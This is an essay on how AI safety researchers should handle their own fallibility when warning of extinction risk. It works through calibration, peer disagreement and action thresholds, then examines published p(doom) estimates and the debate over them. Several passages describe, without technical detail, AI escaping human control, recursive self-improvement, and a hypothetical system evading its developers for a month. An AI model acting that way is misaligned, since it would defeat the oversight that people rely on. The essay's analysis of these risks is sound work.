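# Should AI Safety Researchers Doubt Their Own Warnings? Fallibility in Scientific Risk Communication

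## Calibration, disagreement and the two kinds of error

Scientists who warn the public of a danger can be wrong, and seismologists, climate scientists and physicists have all had to work out how to allow for that. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem in an extreme form. Some of the best known among them say publicly that AI could kill everyone. Some also state their p(doom), an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions and time frames vary between speakers, and people who know the field about equally well can give numbers that differ by a factor of ten or more.

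A researcher who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10%, and admits to being fallible, faces three separate questions: what to believe, what governments and companies should do about the danger, and what to say in public. Arguments about AI risk often confuse these questions. "You could be wrong" is relevant to what the researcher should believe, but it does not settle what to do about the danger, since people insure houses that they do not expect to burn. Whether a warning will frighten people matters when deciding what to say in public, but it does not change the probability of disaster.

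### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Jeffrey (1956) treated the odds at which a person will bet as a sign of their credence, just as the height of a column of mercury is a sign of temperature, with both reliable only within a certain range. A bet on extinction falls well outside that range because nobody could collect the winnings.

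Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated person gives each of many claims a 10% chance of being true, about one in ten will be. Calibration is valuable but limited. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that is sensitive to both things, calibration and the ability to tell one day from another. In the form now common, one takes the gap between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *x* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all *n* forecasts:

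B = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his original scale runs from 0 to 2.) Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of ten events and one of them happens. Nine of the forecasts score 0.01 each and the tenth scores 0.81, for an average of 0.09. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who gave 80% to the event that happened and 5% to each of the others would score about 0.006. But someone who gave all ten events a 0% chance would score 0.10, hardly worse than the calibrated forecaster, so over a short run the score is a weak check on overconfidence about rare events.

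Brier wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing whatever would score well instead of what they believed. Squaring the errors removes the incentive to do this. Someone who believes an event has probability *p* and announces *q* can expect a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggeration and false modesty both increase the expected penalty.

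Calibration does not directly help us judge a forecast of extinction. It is a property of a set of forecasts, while a single event either happens or does not, so the observed frequency is 0% or 100% and matches no credence in between. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 1% gets a squared-error penalty of 0.0001 and one who said 10% gets 0.01. The penalties would be the same if the real risk had been one in three and humanity had been lucky. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Even with repeatable events, evidence of calibration builds slowly. A perfectly calibrated person who makes a hundred independent forecasts at 10% may see anything from about four to sixteen of them come true by chance alone. A researcher can build up a record on other, shorter-range questions, which is some evidence of good judgement but does not test the forecast of extinction.

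### Disagreement as evidence

A researcher who cannot check the forecast can still look for signs that the reasoning behind it is unreliable. Philosophers call such signs higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about one's own reasoning rather than about the risk itself. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, gives the example of someone who does a calculation late in the evening. Even if they take the same steps they would have taken in the morning, their answer deserves less confidence, because tired people make mistakes. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, imagines a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. A volunteer with a 50% chance of having taken the drug should trust their own algebra much less, even if they were given a placebo and their algebra is flawless. An onlooker who works on the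 same problem without taking a pill has no such reason to doubt their own algebra.

Peer disagreement, or disagreement with someone about as well informed and capable as oneself, works in a similar way. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. Even philosophers who resist the general lesson typically accept that the first friend should become much less sure of $43 and not think it significantly more likely than $45.

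Philosophers differ on how far this carries over to harder questions. On the conciliatory view, a person should move towards their peers' opinions, often a long way. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strong form called the equal weight view, on which a peer's assessment counts for as much as one's own. As Kelly describes it, a person at 80% and a peer at 20% should both move to 50%. On the steadfast view, a person may hold firm, at least in some cases. According to Christensen, the two sides disagree about whether a person may use the disputed reasoning itself to conclude that the peer has made a mistake. Conciliationists forbid this, because otherwise a novice could dismiss a whole profession with "they disagree with me, and I am right, so they are wrong". Kelly takes a middle position, on which a person's beliefs should depend on both the original evidence and what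 peers made of it, so someone who read the evidence correctly may hold fairly firm rather than go halfway.

Elga's main argument concerns two equally good judges of a horse race who name different winners. If one of them may stay 70% confident of being right, that judge gains evidence of being the better judge merely by disagreeing, which is absurd. Kelly replies with a case in which the evidence supports 20%, one person sees this, and the other mistakenly arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, they ignore evidence that both still have. Splitting the difference is even harder to defend if both make mistakes, arriving at 70% and 90%, because they could then make 80% reasonable just by comparing estimates. Christensen answers that taking proper account of a colleague's dissent is only one duty among several and does not excuse the original mistake. That seems right, and it removes much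 of the force of Kelly's cases. Kelly also accepts that a mathematician with a correct proof should lose confidence in it if one competent colleague after another rejects it.

If a researcher estimates a risk at 10% and one peer estimates it at 1%, a plain average, which is one of several formulas for pooling opinions, gives 5.5%. On Kelly's view, the researcher may stay closer to 10% if that was the better reading of the evidence, but neither of them can be certain that it was. So the practical advice differs less than the names of the views suggest. Doubt can also justify a higher estimate, since a peer at 30% would give the researcher the same reason to go up.

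The main difficulty in the AI case is deciding who counts as a peer. Elga offers no rule for judging how good an adviser is, and Kelly observes that track records are much easier to come by in weather forecasting than in metaphysics. Forecasts of extinction are closer to metaphysics in this respect. Kelly also notes that agreement among peers counts for less when they reached it less independently, and AI researchers read the same papers and often share employers. Another problem for the conciliatory view is that some of its holders' peers reject it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a thoroughly conciliatory view then leads to incoherent advice, and instead adopts one that is conciliatory on many matters but not on disagreement itself.

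### False alarms, misses and the action threshold

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have come, and a miss is a failure to warn of one that does. Given the same evidence, a person can usually make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other, so the right balance depends on how much harm each does. Jeffrey sets out the standard rule: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. This rule implies an action threshold, which is the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking.

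Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the harm would cost 50, and the precaution prevents the harm half the time. If the harm has probability *p*, the precaution saves on average p × 0.5 × 50 = 25p units. The precaution is worth taking when 25p is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 4%.

| Probability of the harm | Average loss prevented | Gain after paying for the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | +4 |
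| 10% | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| 4% | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A researcher who listens to the critics and halves an estimate from 20% to 10% has changed their mind a good deal about the world, and should still support the precaution. One who comes down to 2% should not. Someone who cannot choose between 20% and 2%, and thinks each equally likely to be right, should act as if the figure were 11%. Not knowing the probability is no reason, on this rule, to treat it as low. (If the worry is that the whole argument behind the estimate may be flawed, which is known as model uncertainty, the debate over particle colliders produced a formula for it.)

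The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If the precaution works one time in ten instead of one in two, the threshold rises to 20%, and the researcher who puts the danger at 10% should drop the precaution even though their estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Precautions can also do harm. A pause in AI development might delay useful medicines or let less careful developers take the lead. If the precaution works one time in two but has a 2% chance of causing some other harm of 50 units, the expected loss from taking it doubles and the threshold becomes 8%. The example also assumes a single decision with no chance to wait and learn more, and it leaves out whether the people who bear the losses from the precaution are the people who benefit.

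A more troubling objection is that the threshold shrinks as the harm grows. If the harm rises from 50 units to 50 million, the threshold falls to 4 in 100 million, a probability nobody can tell from zero. Anyone who could describe a large enough disaster could then demand almost any precaution, and two people with opposite disasters in mind could demand opposite precautions. Jeffrey saw this pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes faith worthwhile, and worked through a mock case in which a prize of 1,000 units justifies the effort at a probability of 0.001. Jeffrey remarked that the theses in such arguments are typically very vague. Philosophers have suggested capping the value of any outcome or ignoring probabilities below some floor, but have not agreed on either. The objection counts against the argument that one chance in a million ought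 to be enough, but it has little force against a researcher who honestly believes the probability is 10%, because the case for a precaution then does not depend on the loss being vast.

### Inductive risk

Scientists also have to weigh these errors. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that "strong enough" depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want far more assurance that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how probable Manhattan Project scientists had needed it to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. The philosopher Carl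 Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance that scientists accept a false claim or reject a true one. Scientists rely on values when they weigh the harm each error would do, and so decide how much evidence to demand.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, so a single verdict from the scientist would serve either the vet or the physician badly. He thought the scientist should instead give both of them the probability and let each decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* accepts the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so must still decide how sure to be before accepting it. Jeffrey denied that scientists should accept hypotheses of that sort either, but admitted that the difficulties with the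 probabilistic picture of science might be fatal to it.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examines choices that scientists make before they have a result to report. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study in which rats received dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 and reached different tumour counts. In the last round, seven experts could not agree and settled the matter by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless will produce misses and lax regulation, while calling them all cancerous will produce false alarms and needless costs for industry. Officials who see only the final figure cannot tell how pathologists classified the borderline slides, so Jeffrey's division of labour does not free scientists from weighing these errors. Douglas adds that scientists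 are responsible for the foreseeable results of being wrong because people treat what they affirm as authoritative. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey.

An estimate of p(doom) consists almost entirely of judgement calls like those on the borderline slides. It has no laboratory count behind it and depends a good deal on which arguments the researcher finds worth taking seriously, so Douglas's point applies fully to how the researcher arrives at the number. That is a reason to disclose those judgements, but not to adjust the number to suit the stakes. Douglas does not suggest adjusting it, and insists that wanting a claim to be true is no argument for it. A researcher who believes 2% but says 10% because extinction would be so terrible counts the harm twice, since listeners will weigh it again when they decide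 what to do. With the figures above, they would take a precaution that isn't worthwhile. If the researcher believes 10% but says 2% to avoid sounding alarmist, they would reject a worthwhile precaution.

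## Evan Hubinger's estimate of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years, first at its rival OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. On X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and improves itself. He wrote that the people making AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it a sham,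 and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. He replied on X that Coxon was correct and wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His personal estimate of the probability was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to.

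### What the estimate contained

This was fairly exact for a public warning. Hubinger gave a lower bound on the probability that all humans will die by about September 2036. That event is narrower than the "comparable catastrophe" that many people include in their p(doom). The estimate is Hubinger's own, and NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* notes that it is not an official Anthropic estimate.

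Other warnings from the same week were less precise. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, wrote that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad to extinction and complained that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, said he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Here Christiano explains more than Hubinger does about how the disaster would happen, but he gives no probability that people will build superintelligence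 without that alignment.

Hubinger did not explain how he reached his estimate or what would make him raise or lower it. He also gave no upper bound, so "more than 10%" is consistent with a belief of 11% or 90%. The missing bound doesn't matter for a precaution that is justified once the risk reaches 4%, but it leaves open whether to take one that requires a risk of 20%. A BBC report reprinted by GDN Online observed that he did not spell out how AI might wipe people out.

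In a follow-up post, Hubinger wrote that the risk from existing models is low. His worry, in words quoted by Malwarebytes, is "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems design better AI systems, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. This is compatible with his ten-year estimate, which is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. Both judgements also fit Anthropic's August risk report. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarises that report as finding a low risk of catastrophe from AI that does research on its own, with less confidence than before and "early signs of potential acceleration". A reader can infer from the post that Hubinger would be less worried if self-improvement slowed down, though he did not say how much less.

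### How the claim changed as it spread

Many people heard the estimate with the wrong deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post accurately but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The article probably confuses Hubinger's "within the next decade" with Coxon's "by the end of the decade", which sounds similar but means something else. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also conflates the two in its opening sentence, which has all the researchers warning that AI could destroy humanity "this decade".

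The slip more than doubles the estimated risk. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 2.4% a year and more than 20% over the ten years. The gap is wider if Hubinger thinks the risk is concentrated in the later years, as he may well. Anyone who remembers the estimate as "by 2030" will also think in January 2031 that he has been proved wrong, even though his ten-year period will have more than five years left.

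Other accounts change other parts of the statement. Maxwell's opening sentence drops the "more than" and adds "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in the post. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) weakens the figure to "a non-zero chance", which even a firm sceptic could accept. Red Hot Cyber writes that Hubinger thinks "the percentage will exceed 10% within the next decade", which means that the probability will rise past 10% at some later date and omits his current figure. Briefly's *Shut It Down* presents him as a former employee, although the statement was forceful largely because he still worked at the company. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* presents the warning as a threat.

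Even people who read the full sentence interpreted it differently. Axios observed that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while outsiders hear a safety alarm. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The outsiders understood the figure correctly. If 10% is Hubinger's credence, it already includes his uncertainty, and for a decision that cannot wait it counts as much as a 10% based on accident statistics. But his estimate should change more easily with new evidence. A figure based on thousands of flights should hardly change after one more, whereas a judgement about untested systems might reasonably halve or double within a year.

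### The case against extinction probabilities

The fullest argument against such numbers was already two years old. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments acting on these forecasts. They do not object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event, or to researchers and companies making forecasts. But a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and when the restriction depends on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor look for such a justification in three places.

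Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the accident rate among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, and their accident rate is the base rate. For extinction by AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that nearly all the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build superintelligence or lose control of it, and that none of these cases is evidence about either question.

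A reliable theory can substitute for past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they have data on thousands of small ones and enough physics to extrapolate. Researchers have no equivalent for AI. Some have estimated how much computation human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

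The only remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that calling an estimate subjective merely excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which well-informed participants still gave answers that differed by a factor of a hundred or more after months of trying to persuade each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a forecaster's success on other questions is not enough to justify trust, and they give a thought experiment to show why. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1%. F is the better forecaster, but G errs on only one event in a hundred, and each error barely worsens G's score. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F comes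 out ahead on the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

The arithmetic is right, but the result assumes that F and G answer different questions. Most of those trillion forecasts are needed to average out the luck of who got which events. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels, and something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. More importantly, the example is about telling 1% from one in a million. A habit of saying 10% about things that almost never happen is much easier to detect. If someone's 10% forecasts are sound and independent, the chance that none of thirty comes true is about 4%. So this part of the argument has little force against a figure like Hubinger's. The argument about reference classes still applies in full. If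 someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens will land within a year, their record on elections would not persuade anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who become AI researchers tend to believe already that AI can change the world, and they then work among others who believe it. Within the AI safety community, Narayanan and Kapoor say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens incurs an infinite penalty, so unsure forecasters lean towards higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that there are also reasons for underestimates, but they find those less persuasive and set them aside because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

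### Replies

A reader's comment beneath the essay asks whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor call such restrictions unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That is also a judgement about how probable extinction is under different policies, and it has no reference class either. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

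On the question of what to believe, the reader has the stronger argument. The burden of proof is a principle about what governments may do, so it can't justify assigning a low probability. A person who rejects every estimate for lack of evidence has no more reason to believe 0.01% than 10%.

A second comment notes that astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, because its path does not otherwise depend on what people do. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. The same problem applies to Hubinger's figure, which he gave without saying whether it assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are. If it already allows for a strong response to warnings, the risk without one is higher than he said.

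After his post, several critics again objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public takes "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting extinction and Hubinger graduated only in 2019. Gold wants insiders to explain how things could go wrong without giving a percentage, and endorses an essay by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill arguing that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and says it rests on the speaker's reputation rather than a method.

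They are right about the borrowed authority, and Hubinger could have reduced it by adding a sentence on where the number came from. But dropping the number would hide the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which they consider about a thousand times too high for that label. They offer this as proof that people read numbers differently. It is at least as good evidence that people read "optimist" differently, which nobody would have noticed without the 15%. Similarly, when Gold says that AI poses "serious risks", a reader cannot tell whether that means one in ten or one in ten thousand.

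A number also lets a forecaster say in advance what would change it. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that AI is on course to kill everyone at 10%. If it is, she thinks there is a 60% chance that some system escapes its developers' control for a month before 2030. If it isn't, she puts that chance at 20%. Her 10% estimate should then rise to 25% if a system does escape, and fall to about 5% if none does. Critics could dispute the 60% and the 20%, and events would provide evidence about the risk. Hubinger gave no such probabilities, so readers could compare his number with other estimates but had little way to check it.

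Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, objects instead that people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation as well as to guide decisions, and that even an accurate prediction may not help. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in laptops and games consoles. Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulation or defences. Narayanan and Kapoor's response that September lends his view some support. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they published an essay on defences that would still work if alignment failed, such as close monitoring of AI systems and plans for restoring critical infrastructure after an attack, rather than addressing the 10% directly.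 People can discuss such defences without agreeing on a probability, though they need some idea of it to decide how much to spend.

### Who gains from alarm

Anthropic was weeks away from first selling shares to the public, at a valuation Axios put at up to $2 trillion. Some commentators thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, and others thought it was marketing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes several versions of the marketing charge: that talk of danger advertises how powerful the product is, distracts from present harms, or invites regulation that only large companies can survive.

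Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for years, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This is good evidence that the worry did not begin as marketing. It is weaker support for Hubinger's number, because the survey question also covered outcomes that people could survive, and academics with no financial stake can share the selection effects that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It also does not answer Benthall, who accepts that the concern is old but objects to hearing that it is especially urgent just as the companies go public.

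Hubinger's post would be an odd way to promote his company, since he told prospective investors that it had no plan for its central safety problem. Coxon had left the industry and so had even less to gain from promoting it.

Staff also have reasons to keep quiet. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private, and Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If so, insiders' public statements understate what they believe. Outsiders cannot verify private remarks, though Axios reported that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried over several months. People who stay at a company also have a motive to believe that their work is defensible. These pressures push in opposite directions and nobody has measured them, so a listener has no basis for adjusting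 the 10% up or down by a fixed amount. Evidence that the speakers are sincere doesn't help either, since sincere people are often wrong.

### Two outsiders weigh the warning

The mathematician Timothy Gowers is an outsider with no stake in the AI companies. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes how he came to examine the question after his colleague Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers was no expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were high. He notes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

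Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI. He knew that very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. This is higher-order evidence, and he responded to it by studying the arguments, without first moving his opinion halfway towards theirs. He sorts arguments into layers. The first holds the objections that occur to everyone, the second the standard answers to those, and so on. His own main objection had been that an AI would need wants to want to kill us, and he now places it in the first layer. He asks readers to notice that their first objections have answers, which need answers in turn, but he does not ask them to accept any particular view of the risk.

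He is also candid about why he took so long. If he had come to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would have felt obliged to act, and he preferred not to find out. This bias towards complacency probably affects many more people than the enthusiasm of AI researchers does. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mention it in their discussion of upward biases.

Alexander's exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker was less gentle. Alexander challenged him to a debate, and Pinker replied in September with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), which said that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". One of his arguments was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the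 world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his case needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of models is more capable than the last, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He also points to Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 the language model GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially, but it kept improving fast.

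This is a fair way to question whether someone is a peer, because it does not assume the disputed conclusion. It also partly answers the complaint that nobody has a record in this area. But the record is about what AI can do, so it gives much more reason to prefer Alexander's judgement on whether machines will surpass people than on whether such machines would kill everyone, a question on which neither has a record.

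Pinker returned to the argument in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. In a mock verdict on the dispute, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25–30% and that Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also finds that, despite this disagreement, both men consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban.

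## Geoffrey Hinton and the opinions of other experts

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He usually puts the risk at 10 to 20%, a figure he has said allows for the opinions of people who think the danger is smaller. In 2024 he said that his own view was above 50%. Hubinger did not say whether his figure made a similar allowance.

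### Hinton's numbers since 2023

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity". According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, laughed, and added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." Many news articles quoted only the words "not inconceivable", which could describe a 1% chance as well as a 40% chance. Just before this exchange he had been talking about what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons, so he may have had human misuse in mind as much as AI acting on its own.

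BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported in June that Hinton saw a 50-50 chance of AI outsmarting humanity. AI could outsmart people without killing them, so this is different from an estimate of the existential threat. Later that month METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, posted a recorded question-and-answer session with him. In it he said of the existential threat, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He said he doesn't usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that a plausible figure, allowing for "the opinions of everybody I know", was 10 to 20%.

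The lower figure is the one that spread. Hinton answered "10% to 20%" on BBC Radio 4 that December, ZME Science reported. In a 2025 CBS interview quoted by Fortune, he said the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. He then narrowed it to 10 to 20%, but TechSpot quotes him as adding that this was "just a wild guess". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that on another occasion he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and called all such numbers "gut feelings".

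He repeated the range to CNN in August 2026, adding that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess" (quoted by Axios). Journalists disagree about what the range measures. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, and Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades.

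On September 9, the day after Hubinger's post, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about its claim of a greater than 10% chance within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes this accurately but also summarises it as "over 10%", which is Hubinger's claim and not quite Hinton's. According to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he called an estimate of 1% foolish and said that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind.

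So the range has hardly moved since 2024, although Hinton now expects the danger much sooner. These views are consistent if the range is the chance that AI ever takes over, because an earlier date need not make a takeover more likely. If the range is the chance within a fixed period, it should have gone up. Some of his figures are compatible; for example, if the risk is the same every year, a 20% chance over twenty years is about 10.6% over ten, close to the figure he accepted on *Newsnight*. But he often gives no period, and the press reports of his 2026 interviews don't mention the private figure, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

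### Two formulas for combining opinions

Hinton did not explain how he got from above 50% to 10 or 20%. The simplest method is the plain average. If *n* people have credences p₁ to pₙ, the pooled probability is

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Another common method averages log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. One takes the natural logarithm of each person's odds, averages the logarithms, and converts the result back into a probability:

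L = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), and then P = e^L / (1 + e^L)

Suppose four people have credences of 50%, 20%, 5% and 1%.

| | Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Person B | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Person C | 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| Person D | 1% | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| Average | 19% | | −2.23, or a probability of about 10% |

The plain average suits someone who thinks one of the four is right but has no idea which. High estimates dominate it. Person A alone contributes 12.5 of the 19 percentage points, and if Person D lowered their estimate from 1% to 0.01%, the average would still be almost 19%.

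Averaging log-odds makes sense for someone who thinks that all four people are looking at much the same evidence but misjudging its strength, and that each is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. On this scale, a drop from 1% to 0.01% is about as large as a drop from 50% to 1%. If Person D's estimate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the pooled figure would fall from about 10% to about 3%. One overconfident sceptic can therefore lower the pooled figure a lot, and a single estimate of exactly 0% would bring it to zero whatever the others thought.

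The formulas also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose all four learn something that doubles the odds of disaster. With log-odds, they get about 18% whether they pool before or after updating. With the plain average, they get 32% if they pool first and 28% if they update first, which is awkward. The plain average has the advantage that its results add up, which is generally not true of pooled log-odds. If the four give separate probabilities for extinction through misuse and extinction through loss of control, with no overlap, their averages sum to the average for extinction from either cause.

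Both formulas are wrong when people have independent evidence. If two people start at 10% and each discovers a different fact that justifies raising the estimate to 20%, someone who knows both facts should be at 36%, because each fact multiplies the odds by 2.25. Either kind of averaging gives 20%. A researcher who averages is therefore assuming that the others mostly have the same evidence.

If Hinton's private figure is 50% and he gives his own opinion the same weight as those of three other people, their estimates must average about 3% for the plain average of all four to be 15%. If he averages log-odds instead, theirs need only average out to about 9%. If he weights dozens of people equally, his own opinion hardly affects the result, and his 10 to 20% mostly reflects what his acquaintances think.

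### Who counts as a peer

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio, who came to share Hinton's concern, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20% in 2023. LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, called the supposed threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" that year, according to TechSpot, and in 2024 he put its probability below 0.01%. Hinton has said that nearly all experts accept a figure above 1%, but LeCun is a prominent exception.

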